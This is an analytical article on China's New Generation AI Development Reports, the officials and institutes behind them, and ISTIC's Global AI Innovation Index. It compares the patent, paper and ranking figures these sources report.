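# Zhao Zhiyun and China's New Generation AI Development Reports since 2020

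## Who writes the reports and what the 2019 edition set out

The China New Generation AI Development Report (中国新一代人工智能发展报告) surveys the state of artificial intelligence in China, with backing from the country's Ministry of Science and Technology. The first edition appeared on 24 May 2019 at a forum in Shanghai, and a second followed in October 2020. Zhao Zhiyun, the official associated with the series, was running both the ministry's information institute and its research centre for AI development in 2021. The reports take their name from a 2017 national plan, which also set the goals needed to make sense of their findings.

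### The 2017 Plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated it into English within two weeks, in *Full Translation*. The plan's drafters began by writing that China already ranked second in the world in international scientific papers and in patents, and led in voice and visual recognition. But they also wrote that it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. The government was therefore already describing its position in terms of papers, patents, companies and talent before any Development Report existed.

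The Plan sets goals for the level of technology, the size of the industry and the state of the law for each of three target dates.

| Date | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law, ethics and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
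| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of laws, ethical norms and policies; an ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications all lead the world; China is the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | A more comprehensive version of the same system |

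The industrial targets are sums of money, so a statistician who accepts the government's definition of the industry can check them. The legal targets, such as having a set of ethical norms "initially" in place, have no such measure, so progress on them is a matter of judgement, and the ministry and its institutes most often make that judgement.

The Plan calls for research on civil and criminal liability for AI, on privacy and on property, and for a system to trace AI decisions and hold someone accountable for them. It calls for early rules on self-driving vehicles and service robots, since those products were already fairly close to use. The stated purpose is to give the new technology a legal basis for rapid application, so law in this part of the Plan serves mostly to ease adoption.

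A separate, stricter passage on supervision provides for two tiers of regulation, one that holds designers responsible for their designs and one that monitors applications, so that oversight covers the algorithm, the product and its use. Companies that abuse data, violate privacy or act against accepted morals were to face heavier penalties. The drafters also called for test methods, a shared test platform and security certification. They saw employment as the first social risk and social ethics as a longer-term one.

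All of this predates the first Development Report by almost two years, so a chapter on ethics in a later edition would not by itself show that the Chinese government had a new concern. A change in proportion would be evidence of that, with more space for governance than in an earlier edition, or less for papers and patents.

### One word for safety and security

That proportion is hard to measure because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", as in a machine that does not injure its user, and "security", as in the protection of a state or a network. Only context can show which is meant, and sometimes it doesn't. The 2017 Plan uses the phrase *anquan jianguan* (安全监管), the supervision of *anquan*, both for a problem that China should study with other countries and in the title of the passage on domestic supervision. Creemers and colleagues translated it as "safety supervision"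 in the first case and "security supervision" in the second. Both translations are defensible, but a reader who searches the English text for "safety" will find only the first.

A search for the Chinese word *anquan* has the opposite problem of catching too much. In the Plan, the word covers national security, the guarding of state secrets, cybersecurity, the security of personal data and the general aim of AI that stays "safe, reliable, and controllable". It also covers public safety, which has its own section. That section presents AI as a means of protection rather than a source of danger, and includes video analysis, biometric identification, police equipment, counter-terrorism, food inspection and early warning of earthquakes and floods. If mentions of *anquan* doubled from one edition of a report to the next, the cause might be a new chapter on testing AI models or one on surveillance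 cameras. A count is therefore useful only if the mentions are sorted by who or what needs protecting, and from what.

### The ministry, its institutes and Zhao Zhiyun

The ministry's role is to carry out the Plan. At an AI conference in Beijing on 31 October 2019, five months after the first Development Report, Li Meng, then a vice-minister, listed what it had done so far. According to Huanqiu's Chinese news report on the conference, *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿*, he began with a national research programme for new-generation AI and 15 "open innovation platforms" that the ministry had built around leading AI companies. He then cited a national expert committee on AI governance and a set of governance principles as proof of China's basic attitude, that it would develop AI responsibly. He also listed pilot zones in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Hefei, where local governments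 could try out the technology and policies for it. In 2019, then, governance was one item on a ministry agenda that was mainly about building things.

The ministry that backs the Development Report is also responsible for the programme it surveys, so the report is not an outside audit. The report's compilers have good access to official data, but they also have a reason to find progress.

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) is the ministry's analysis arm. Zhao described scientific and technological information work to staff and students at Wuhan University on 29 May 2021. According to Wuhan University's *A Reflection on the Scientific and Technological Information Work* (2021), Zhao summed up its purpose as "ears and eyes, top soldiers and staff officers". That meant advising the central government on strategic decisions, and providing ministries and local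 governments with studies of bottleneck technologies such as chips and early warning of disruptive ones. Zhao added that companies need these services even more than government departments do.

The institute appears to monitor technological competition between countries on China's behalf. That would partly explain its preference for papers, patents and rankings, which allow quicker comparison with rivals than ethical codes do.

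On the day of the Wuhan talk, Zhao was Communist Party secretary and director of ISTIC, and director of the ministry's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Research Center. Zhao still held both ISTIC posts on 20 March 2023, when Wuhan University's president received a delegation from the institute, according to the university's *Pingwen Zhang Met with Zhiyun Zhao’s Team* (2023). That July, China Daily's *Event showcases nation's leading role, breakthroughs in artificial intelligence* (2023) quoted Zhao as director-general of ISTIC at the launch of the institute's ranking of countries. These sources show that Zhao led ISTIC until at least July 2023, but not who leads it in 2026.

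ISTIC compiles the country ranking, but Zhao's post there does not make the Development Report an ISTIC publication. Xinhua's *China's AI-related patent filings register double-digit growth* (2020) credited the 2020 Development Report to researchers from more than ten organisations and named only one of them, the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development. Of Zhao's posts, the one at the AI research centre is closer to the series, at least in name. A change of subject between a Development Report and a later ISTIC release may therefore reflect a change of authors rather than a trend.

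### The first edition, May 2019

The ministry's survey first appeared at the Pujiang Innovation Forum, a yearly meeting in Shanghai on science and technology policy. The forum's grand opening the next day, 25 May, was as much a political event as a scientific one. Tongji University's *2019 Pujiang Innovation Forum Successfully Held in Shanghai* (2019) lists among the speakers Li Qiang, then Shanghai's Party secretary, the science minister Wang Zhigang, and Heng Swee Keat, Singapore's finance minister.

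The best-documented findings of the 2019 edition concern education. China Daily reported from the launch that more than 30 Chinese universities had opened schools of AI, and that 75 had set up majors in AI or majors that combined it with another subject. The edition also covered secondary schools. East China Normal University had published the country's first high school textbook on AI in 2018, and 40 high schools were taking part in a pilot programme to teach AI.

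The 2017 Plan had cited a shortage of talent and made training an AI workforce one of its supporting measures. These figures show how quickly universities responded, but they count only institutions. They don't measure how many students each new school enrolled, how many graduated or how good the teaching was.

The edition also listed poor links between universities and industry among the country's weaknesses. A speaker at the launch named Wang, quoted by China Daily, was more positive, saying that technology teams from Shanghai's universities now often start businesses in Suzhou, in the neighbouring province. Both statements can be true, because start-ups by academics may be common around Shanghai, one of the richest parts of China, while research and business remain poorly connected elsewhere.

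The 2019 school and university figures give a usable baseline for comparing later editions on education, but a weak one on governance, because they don't show how much space the 2019 edition gave to law, ethics or security. The 2017 Plan is a better starting point for arguing that governance gained ground after 2019, because the place of governance in it is clear.

### A near-namesake from Tianjin

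Six days before the Shanghai launch, another institute released a report with almost the same title. The ministry's series is called 中国新一代人工智能发展报告. Huanqiu's *我国人工智能经济将迎来黄金发展期* gives the other report's title as 中国新一代人工智能**科技产业**发展报告, which adds four characters meaning "technology industry". In English translation the titles differ by only a word or two, so it is easy to quote one report under the name of the other.

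The Chinese Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies publishes the Tianjin industry report. The Chinese Academy of Engineering and the Tianjin city government founded the institute in 2017, according to Xinhua's *China's academic ecology fuels AI industry* (2019), and its chief economist, Liu Gang, is the report's lead author. Liu's team launches the report at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin, not at the Pujiang forum. The series is also the older of the two. The 2021 edition was the fourth in four years, according to Nankai University's *The China Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies* (2021), so the first came out in 2018.

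Liu's team covers a narrower subject than the ministry's survey. It builds a list of AI companies and studies what they do and how they connect with one another. For 2019 it counted 745 in China, or 21.67 per cent of a world total of 3,438, compared with 1,446 in the United States. Beijing had 43.2 per cent of the Chinese companies. Three-quarters of the 745 applied AI to a particular business, 22 per cent developed the technology itself, and 2.8 per cent worked on basic research. By 2021 the list had grown to 2,205 companies, and that year's edition focused on the merging of AI with the rest of the economy, especially manufacturing.

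Xinhua's English term for one of the business lines in the 2019 edition, "intelligent security", can also mislead. The Chinese term in Huanqiu's account is 智能安防, the trade name for cameras, alarms and access control. It does not contain the word *anquan* (safety or security) and has nothing to do with making AI safe.

Mixing up the two series can produce false trends. The number 75 appears in both for 2019, as the number of universities with AI majors in the ministry's survey and the number of research institutions working on AI in the Tianjin report. The paper counts are more misleading. Liu's team credited 94 universities that had AI schools or research institutes with 19,374 papers in 2018, while the ministry's 2020 edition put China's total for 2019 at 28,700. Comparing those figures would give growth of 48 per cent in a year, but the growth rate in the ministry's own series was 12.4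 per cent.

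## The 2020 Development Report

The second edition came out on 22 October 2020, seventeen months after the first, and was also released at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai. Its figures are for 2019, and the press reported those on papers, patents, companies and university courses. The full Chinese text is hard to find, so outsiders know the edition mostly from a few short news items in English.

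### The launch and the compilers

The forum ran from 22 to 30 October and had 16 thematic sessions on subjects from finance to global health, according to the organisers' brief, *以科技创新与合作共治推进全球创新与发展* (2020). The brief lists Premier Li Keqiang first among the Chinese guests, who also include Li Meng, the vice-minister who had presented the ministry's AI programme in Beijing a year earlier. The report came out on the first day, at what Synced's *New Report Number Shows AI Patent Applications in China Exceeded 30,000* calls the forum's "Results Conference".

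The theme that year was 科技合作与创新共治, roughly "scientific cooperation and joint governance of innovation". "Governance" here seems to mean countries and institutions managing innovation together, so the theme doesn't show whether the report had turned towards regulating AI.

Xinhua named only the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development as the report's compiler. The state broadcaster CGTN also named the Ministry of Science and Technology, in a text that CeciliaQ (2020) reposted on a China Daily forum as *China's AI-related patent filings exceed 30,000 in 2019*. If CGTN was right, the ministry helped write the survey of its own programme as well as backing it.

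None of the English accounts mentions Zhao Zhiyun, either as a compiler or as a speaker. No known Chinese-language account records any remarks by Zhao at the launch.

### Papers, companies and degrees

Xinhua reported from the launch that China published 28,700 AI papers in 2019, up 12.4 per cent from the year before, which implies about 25,500 in 2018. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers worldwide in the previous five years, 21 came from China, the second-highest number for any country. The annual total measures volume, so it can grow without any increase in the number of China's papers among the most cited.

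Xinhua mentioned machine learning and brain-inspired computing as examples of strong research. Synced's *AI Patent Application Exceeds 30,000 and 180 Universities Add AI Majors* adds "neural network interpretation", the study of how a network arrives at its output. Researchers often justify such work on safety grounds, but it appears in a list of scientific achievements, with no sign that the compilers connected it to risk.

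The edition also reported that 83 per cent of China's AI companies were in three regions: Beijing and its surroundings, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area, which joins part of Guangdong province to Hong Kong and Macao. Research was similarly concentrated, with Guangdong and Beijing leading in patent applications and Beijing, Jiangsu and Guangdong producing the most research results. The press accounts don't give the number of companies, so the 83 per cent figure can't be used to measure growth.

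On education, the 2020 edition reported that 180 universities had received approval in 2019 to offer undergraduate degrees in AI, and that 11, including Peking University, had set up AI colleges or research institutes. These figures aren't comparable with those in the 2019 edition, which counted all existing programs and found 75 universities with AI majors and more than 30 with AI schools. Synced's wording indicates that the 2020 edition counted only the year's additions, since it describes the 180 universities as having "added" majors during the year and the 11 as having established "new" institutes. If the 2020 figures were totals, the number of universities with AI schools would have fallen by almost two-thirds while the number with AI majors more than doubled, which is implausible. The additions do show that AI teaching continued to expand quickly.

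### How the paper count compares with others

Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), part of a yearly statistical survey of the field, covers the same period but divides research output into several series. It has separate sections, each broken down by geographic area, for peer-reviewed publications, journal articles, conference papers and preprints on arXiv, an open online archive. Citations to journal articles and to conference papers also have separate sections. The press gave the Development Report's figure of 28,700 as a single total, and it's unclear which Stanford series it should be compared with.

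The choice matters a lot in AI, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. According to Synced, the compilers also found that China was becoming more active and influential at the top international conferences. They may have treated conferences separately and left conference papers out of the total, though no account confirms this.

A later Chinese count suggests that the ministry's compilers used a narrow definition. China produced 273,900 AI publications in 2024, more than four and a half times as many as in 2015, according to a white paper covered in Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025). That puts the 2015 total at roughly 60,000, twice the Development Report's figure for 2019, even though the field grew throughout those years.

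The ministry's lower total is more likely to come from counting only papers in a selective index, or only those with AI as their main subject, than from language. International databases tend to undercount Chinese research, so a ministry count that fully covered Chinese-language journals should have been higher than an international one. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that its own figures undercount Chinese research because the models that pick out AI papers work only on English titles or abstracts, and the underlying sources lack many Chinese journals.

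The same dataset credits a paper to every country where at least one author has an affiliation, so a paper by researchers in Beijing and California counts once for China and once for the United States. If the count of the 100 most-cited papers used the same rule, some of China's 21 could also be counted as American. The compilers may have used a stricter rule, such as crediting only the lead author's country, which would change what the figure means.

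### One year, two patent counts

China received more than 30,000 AI patent applications in 2019, an increase of 52.4 per cent, according to the report. Most of the press put this figure in the headline, but within weeks other official bodies published much larger ones.

On 23 November 2020 the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which is affiliated with China's internet regulator, gave its own count of AI patent filings for 2019, according to the South China Morning Post's *China tops world in AI patent filings*. The next day China Daily's *Innovations in AI Go Full Steam Ahead* (2020) appeared on the website of the patent office, CNIPA, with figures from two agencies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. China Daily's *Nation leads the world in applications for AI patents* (2019) had covered an earlier count by one of these agencies. In a notice, CNIPA (2020) had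 also published a figure from a report on the value of Chinese AI patents.

| Who counted | Period | AI patent applications |
|---|---|---|
| Development Report | 2019 | Over 30,000 |
| Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies | 2019 | Over 110,000 |
| Two agencies of the industry ministry | January to October 2020 | 101,734 |
| The same two agencies | Running total to October 2020 | 694,000 |
| One of those agencies, a year earlier | Running total to October 2019 | Over 440,000 |
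| Report on patent value, published by CNIPA | Running total to November 2019 | 91,838 |

The first two rows cover the same country and year, but the second figure is more than three and a half times the first. The 101,734 figure covers only ten months of the following year, but it is clearly on the scale of the larger figure. The running totals for late 2019 are even further apart, with one almost five times the other.

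The Development Report's figure is consistent with the smallest total, 91,838. Its growth rate implies about 19,700 applications in 2018, so 2018 and 2019 together come to about 50,000, which is a plausible share of that total. The Cyberspace Academy's figure cannot be consistent with it, because its 110,000 for 2019 alone is more than the report on patent value found for all years combined. Organizations in Beijing were evidently using at least two definitions of an AI patent.

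The industry ministry's agencies used a broad definition of AI. China Daily's *Growth in AI patents as country invests in tech* (2020) reports that they classed 18.38 per cent of the patent applications as cloud computing, 17.72 per cent as computer vision, 14.52 per cent as deep learning, 12.36 per cent as autonomous driving and 9.55 per cent as intelligent robots. The agencies included cloud computing, the renting out of computers over the internet, as a supporting technology for AI, but many engineers would not call it AI.

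If the shares also hold for the 101,734 applications of 2020, excluding cloud computing, cars and robots leaves about 60,700. Counting only computer vision and deep learning reduces the number to about 32,800, close to the Development Report's figure for 2019. The match is partly luck, since the periods differ and nobody has published the definition the report's compilers used. But a stricter list of technologies could account for the whole gap without any miscounting.

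Other differences in method probably matter less or are harder to measure. A count might include only Chinese applicants, for example, but they received 81 per cent of the granted patents covered by the report on patent value, so leaving out foreigners would remove perhaps a fifth. Grouping documents by invention has a larger effect. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence patent applications* counts each group as a single patent, and its dataset has just over 360,000 groups worldwide, fewer than the industry ministry's agency had found for China alone by October 2019.

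China Daily reported that AI applications had risen by more than 56 per cent year on year in January to October 2020. This rate appears to describe the running total rather than new applications, because 694,000 is 56.3 per cent more than 444,000, and the agency's total a year earlier was "more than 440,000". The total grew by about 250,000 in twelve months, but the agencies dated only 101,734 of these applications to 2020. The other 148,000 can't all have come in during November and December 2019, so either the agencies widened their search or the total includes older applications that patent offices had only recently made public. Our World in Data leaves the latest years out of its dataset because of such delays.

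The Development Report's increase of 52.4 per cent is the growth in one year's applications over the previous year's, while the 56.3 per cent figure comes from comparing two accumulated stocks, so neither confirms the other despite their similarity.

Only 25,431 of the 91,838 applications in the report on patent value had led to a granted patent. Worldwide, ten times as many AI applications were published in 2019 as in 2013, and examiners had yet to look at most of them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chinese companies also had policy incentives to file. Catherine Zheng, a patent lawyer in Hong Kong, said in Asia IP's *Artificial intelligence related patent filings exceed 30,000 in China* (2020) that the government had promoted AI patenting by private firms since 2015, and that local governments offered tax breaks and subsidies to AI industries. The 52.4 per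 cent rise therefore partly reflects how firms responded to these policies, and is weak evidence that Chinese AI became that much more inventive in a year.

### Governance, ethics and Covid-19

The English coverage does not mention law, ethics, security or the pandemic. Xinhua's report comes closest, saying that the edition covers the implementation of the national AI plan and the "challenges and trends for future development", but it does not name any of the challenges.

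The 2020 report may still have covered these subjects, even though the press coverage omits them. Xinhua, CGTN and Asia IP printed the same figures in almost the same words, and Synced's two short items include most of them. All four outlets probably drew on a single press text, in which case their omissions reflect one choice of highlights. The report also had an obvious reason to discuss governance, since it surveyed the progress of the 2017 Plan, which set 2020 as the date for China's first ethical norms and regulations on AI. That doesn't prove the report has a chapter on governance, and anyone who cites the 2020 edition as a step towards governance needs the Chinese text to support the claim.

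The absence of Covid-19 is easier to understand, because the reported figures end in 2019, before the pandemic spread. Other Chinese reports from 2020 did cover it. The industry ministry's agencies counted 3,036 patent applications related to the disease, for uses such as monitoring its spread and allocating resources. The 2020 edition of the Tianjin industry report cited the pandemic's shock as one reason AI was merging with the wider economy, according to Huanqiu.

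### Were there later editions?

The Development Report of October 2020 is the last confirmed edition, though later ones that drew little attention may exist. The ministry is not known to have announced an end to the series, and no known source explains why it might have ended it. ISTIC, the ministry's information institute, began publishing its ranking of countries in 2021, but no source describes the ranking as a replacement.

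Two other publications can look like the missing editions. One is the "China Artificial Intelligence Development Report 2020", which came out in Suzhou in April 2021 (CGTN, 2021). Its English title lacks only the words "New Generation", but its launch and figures are different. It counts 390,000 Chinese patent applications over ten years, 74.7 per cent of the world total. In July 2026 CCTV News put China's share of AI patents at 60 per cent, but didn't say whether it meant applications or grants, so the two percentages don't show that China's share fell.

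The Tianjin industry report is easier to mistake for a continuation because new editions kept appearing. For the 2020 edition, the team studied 797 leading AI companies. Of these, 581 applied the technology in 18 fields, most often in systems integration and robots and least often in farming. Four years later, the Tianjin institute's *中国新一代人工智能科技产业发展报告（2024）* (2024) still opened with a chapter on when AI companies were founded, where they are, how many people they employ and which have listed on a stock exchange. A citation to a "New Generation AI Development Report" from 2021 or later therefore probably refers to the Tianjin series, and the Chinese title will show whether it does.

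## The Global AI Innovation Index, 2021 to 2026

Less than nine months after the last confirmed Development Report, ISTIC released the Global AI Innovation Index at the World AI Conference, a large annual fair in Shanghai. The index, which ISTIC compiles with Peking University, scores and ranks 46 countries. ISTIC has released an edition at every conference since, and the United States has ranked first and China second each time. The gap between them has changed, perhaps partly because ISTIC changed the index.

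### Editions and scores

ISTIC released the 2020 index on 8 July 2021, and titles stayed a year behind the release date through the 2023 index, which came out in July 2024. In July 2025 the institute switched to the year of release, so no edition has 2024 in its title. The scores still cover the year before release, so the 2025 index scores countries for 2024 and the 2026 index for 2025.

The index also had an earlier round. Liu Yin (2026) wrote in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, a news report in the ministry's own newspaper, that the two institutions had done the study for seven years but presented it in Shanghai for only six. The round not presented there is probably the one in which China came third, since China Daily's *World's top 10 countries in AI innovation* (2021) described second place in the 2020 index as a rise of one rank.

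The 2020 index scores below come from Shanghai Daily's *China a powerhouse as AI race intensifies*, the 2023 scores from Liu Xiaojie's *China Is No. 2 for Global AI Innovation for Fourth Straight Year* (2024), the 2025 scores from the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, and the 2026 scores from Liu Yin. No known account gives scores for the other two editions.

| Year in title | Released | United States | China | Gap | Third place |
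|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | July 2021 | 66.31 | 50.6 | 15.71 | South Korea |
| 2021 | September 2022 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| 2022 | July 2023 | Not known | Not known | Not known | United Kingdom |
| 2023 | July 2024 | 74.7 | 52.7 | 22.02 | United Kingdom, 37.9 |
| 2025 | July 2025 | 77.97 | 58.01 | 19.96 | United Kingdom, 36.6 |
| 2026 | July 2026 | 78.44 | 60.49 | 17.95 | Country not named, 39.99 |

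ISTIC announced in 2025 that the gap was narrowing. It had fallen from 22.02 points in the previous edition to 19.96, but was still more than four points wider than in the 2020 index. The gap narrowed again in 2026 and is now 2.24 points wider than the first published one.

The result looks a little better for China when its score is taken as a proportion of the American one. That proportion was 76.3 per cent in the 2020 index, 70.5 per cent in the 2023 index and 77.1 per cent in the 2026 index, so China is now slightly closer to the American score on this measure than it was in the 2020 index. Neither way of comparing the scores is clearly right, because a composite score has no natural unit and its zero may not mean "no AI".

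Most of the widening in the gap between the American and Chinese scores came before July 2024. Between the 2020 and 2023 indexes, the American score rose by 8.4 points and the Chinese score by 2.1. Since then, China has gained 7.8 points and the United States 3.7. Yet ISTIC reported in September 2022 that the gap was closing, according to Chinascope's *China's State Think Tank*, an English summary of a Chinese news item. If that was true of the 2021 index, the gap must have widened again quickly, or the compilers must have changed how they calculated it.

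### What the index measures, and how it changed

On the four main aspects of the 2020 index, China came fourth for infrastructure, third for research and development, third for industrial application and eighth for "innovation resource and environment". It could still come second overall because only the United States beat it consistently.

The 2026 index has five aspects: basic support, resources and environment, research and development, industry and application, and international cooperation and exchange. These are divided into 15 second-level indicators and then 41 third-level ones. International cooperation was added after the first edition and was in place by July 2024, when Liu Xiaojie listed it among the areas that ISTIC assessed. The first edition and the later ones therefore measure slightly different things, which limits comparison of the 15.71-point gap with later gaps.

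Other changes in the results could also reflect a new method. South Korea fell from third in the 2020 index to eighth in the 2022 index, while the United Kingdom rose from sixth to third. The third tier had 24 countries in the 2020 index and 13 in the next. It would be unusual for so many national AI industries to change position in so short a time, even though such industries can change quickly.

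ISTIC's weights and its full list of 41 indicators are not known. The indicators named at the 2026 launch include AI patents granted per head, influential machine-learning models, activity in open-source projects, venture capital, and university courses in AI. The mix of totals and per-head figures matters a great deal for a country of China's size. In the first edition, according to Dahe.cn (2021), a news site in Henan province, China had 290 AI workers per million workers and Singapore had 7,133. China also trained 17 top AI scholars per million university students, compared with 567 in Luxembourg. Giving such ratios more weight would move China down the ranking and small rich countries up.

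A few indicators can noticeably change the overall gap. According to Liu Yin, the gap with the United States shrank by more than ten points on each of four indicators in the 2026 index: data-centre provision, patents granted per head, influential models and open-source activity. If all 41 indicators counted equally, those four would have cut the overall gap by about one point, half of the year's narrowing. Without the weights, this is only a rough estimate, and their real share could be much larger or smaller.

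None of the five aspects is governance, ethics or safety, and none of the indicators named in the press measures them, but Zhao said at the July 2024 launch that the index was meant to reflect trends in global AI "innovation and governance". An indicator on AI law could fall under "resources and environment", or one on international rules under "cooperation and exchange". No known account mentions either, so as far as outsiders can tell, passing or repealing a strict AI safety law would not change a country's score.

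Other Chinese institutions do score governance. On the day ISTIC released its 2026 index, a centre at Fudan University presented a global AI governance index at the same conference, covering capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. China ranked second to the United States in that index too, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). The centre's text, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), has a quotation from Xi Jinping before its table of contents, so it is hardly a detached assessment of Chinese policy. But it shows that Chinese researchers think governance can be scored, and that ISTIC chose not to make it one of its index's main aspects.

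### What ISTIC reported from 2021 to 2025

China's strongest results in the first edition were in quantity. ISTIC counted 55,200 Chinese AI papers for 2019, almost twice the Development Report's total for the same year, and 3,555 of them were in top journals or conferences. It also counted 57,600 patent applications and 16,500 granted patents. By September 2020 China had 823 AI companies with at least ten workers, which had raised $37.7 billion in total. The Development Reports cover the same subjects, and the Index adds the same figures for 45 other countries.

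The 2021 index put the number of companies at 880, a rise of about 7 per cent. It also reported that China still had more of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers than any other country, although its number had fallen from 226 to 188 in a year. Operators choose whether to enter their machines in the list, so the fall may reflect fewer entries rather than fewer computers.

At the launch of the 2022 index in July 2023, Zhao said that China's rankings had risen in networks, talent, education, system innovations and patents. But it still trailed the United States in most other indicators, and China Daily quoted Zhao as saying that "there is still huge room for improvement in innovative scale and quality". The mention of scale is surprising, since China already led the world in several of the first edition's totals. Zhao may have meant the indicators in which the American lead was largest, but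 the article includes no explanation.

A year later Zhao, still the institute's Party secretary, named original innovation and the development and use of data as areas for improvement. ISTIC also reported that the gap in high-level talent was closing as Chinese researchers published more at leading conferences.

By the 2025 index, more than 3,000 Chinese researchers had written papers for top conferences over five years, exceeding the American number for the first time, according to Gao Yang's report in the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* (2025). China's output in top journals and conferences had doubled since 2019. Its remaining weak points were high-value patents and venture capital. ISTIC also described four world trends: large-model development was becoming concentrated in fewer hands as performance differences shrank, AI infrastructure was being built, venture capital was recovering,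 and open-source software was spreading. None of the four concerned safety or regulation. The closest was a call, under infrastructure, for countries to build up AI capacity together.

### The 2026 edition

Huang Qi, who now holds Zhao's former post as Party secretary of ISTIC, presented the 2026 index on 17 July. China came second in all five aspects and in the top two on 23 of the 41 third-level indicators. Its lead over the third-placed country fell slightly, from 21.4 points to 20.5. Britain's score for venture capital rose by almost 35 points in a year, which added to the competition from countries ranked below China.

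Huang stressed efficiency more than size. ISTIC divided each model's score on an "intelligence index" by the computing power used to train it, and found that leading Chinese models did 30.4 per cent better on average than American ones. Huang also said that the best-known Chinese models charged about a quarter as much per token, the small unit of text used for billing developers. Li Xiuquan, who directs a research centre at ISTIC, said, however, that China had fewer highly cited conference papers and less AI computing power, and that the gap in venture capital had grown.

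The written analysis in the 2026 edition emphasises energy. ISTIC expected the electricity use of the world's data centres to grow by an average of 18 per cent a year from 2023 to 2026, or about 64 per cent in all. The United States was far ahead in the size and growth of its computing clusters, and attracted over 80 per cent of the world's venture capital for computing infrastructure in 2025. But ISTIC saw more room in China's power grid, where data centres had an installed capacity equal to about 0.72 per cent of generating capacity, a lower share than in the United States.

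Companies were also changing how they make money from large models. They were moving from general-purpose products to "vertical" ones, built for a single industry, and from training models to inference, or running a finished model to answer users' requests. In 2025, for the first time, specialised AI companies worth over a billion dollars outnumbered general-purpose ones and raised more money. ISTIC also saw model developers becoming service companies that rebuild whole business processes for their clients.

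Governance is also among the main trends. Xinhua's *Chinese report unveils new global AI development trends* (2026) reported that ISTIC saw an "urgent demand" for it worldwide. As evidence of risk, ISTIC cited an 89 per cent rise in AI-driven cyberattacks in 2025, though the launch coverage does not explain who counted them or what made an attack "AI-driven". ISTIC described China's response in terms of diplomacy, saying that the country was promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization and had led or joined the drafting of more than a quarter of AI-related international standards in the previous three years. That share may include standards to which China contributed little, and it does not measure how strict the standards are.

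The commentary adds governance, which was not among the four trends of 2025. The setting alone doesn't explain the addition, since the conference was already doubling as a high-level meeting on global AI governance that year. There is no sign that governance affected any country's score.

### Checks against outside data

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool also put the United States first by a wide margin and China second for 2023, so there is little doubt about the order at the top. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes a method that readers can inspect. The tool covers 36 countries with 42 indicators in eight groups, all drawn from public data, and a panel of experts set the weights. ISTIC's index is similar in size but less open and less well known abroad. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (2025) gave a section to each of nine indexes but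 none to ISTIC's. Two of the nine, the Global Index on Responsible AI and the AI and Democratic Values Index, are about the conduct of AI policy more than its output.

The size of the gap is much harder to confirm, because it depends on the measure. In 2020 American papers received 302,200 citations and Chinese papers 144,800, according to Yicai's report on a Chinese white paper that used Nature Index data. By 2024 the United States had 42.9 per cent of citations of AI papers in top journals and China had 40.2 per cent. On this evidence China has almost caught up in influential research, far faster than its total score would suggest. Stanford's 2026 AI Index ranked China first for citations, publications and patents, according to Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026). The citation rankings probably differ because the 2024 shares cover only top journals.

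Total citations still favour a country that publishes a lot. The International Finance Forum (2025) credited mainland China with 769,000 AI papers, more than anywhere else. But when it combined average citations per paper with the standing of the journals, Switzerland, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, the United States and Australia took the first six places. This supports ISTIC's own view that original research remains a weak point, and suggests that the typical Chinese paper has less influence than the national totals imply.

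The American lead over China is much smaller in model performance than in private investment. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American model was 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, while private investment was 285.9 billion dollars in the United States and 12.4 billion in China. The size of the American lead in an index therefore depends heavily on how much weight the index gives to each measure. Private investment figures also leave out much of China's state funding. *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, published by the Washington think tank ITIF, cites research that found 184 billion dollars of Chinese government venture funding for AI firms between 2000 and 2023, under a broad definition of AI.

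ITIF also raises a more basic objection, that China under Xi Jinping has become far less open with outsiders, especially about what its industry and technology can do. ITIF gives this as a reason for relying on interviews and case studies, and does not measure the decline. If ITIF is right, some parts of ISTIC's index would be less reliable than others. Outsiders can count conference papers, foreign patents and downloads of open-source models, but companies and the state hold much of the evidence on computing power and data centres. ISTIC may have better access to that evidence than foreigners do, but then outsiders can't check the result, and the Chinese figures may not be comparable with those for the other 45 countries.

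Developers outside China are secretive too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable AI systems are also the least transparent, as developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. Researchers use dataset sizes and parameter counts to estimate how much computing power went into a model. ISTIC's finding that Chinese models are 30.4 per cent more efficient depends on knowing the computing power used for American models too, so it probably rests on estimates and is less certain than such a precise figure implies.

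An index like this is still useful because a government can become overconfident if it looks only at papers, or too pessimistic if it looks only at investment. Scoring the same 46 countries on dozens of measures makes it harder to pick the most flattering statistic, and ISTIC has used the results to tell Chinese officials about shortages of original research, data and computing power. It has also placed China well behind the United States for six editions, which would be surprising if the index were purely publicity. The ranks and the weaknesses it identifies are more useful than the total scores, at least until ISTIC publishes its weights and recalculates the early editions with the current method.

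## Generative AI, ethics and security in later releases

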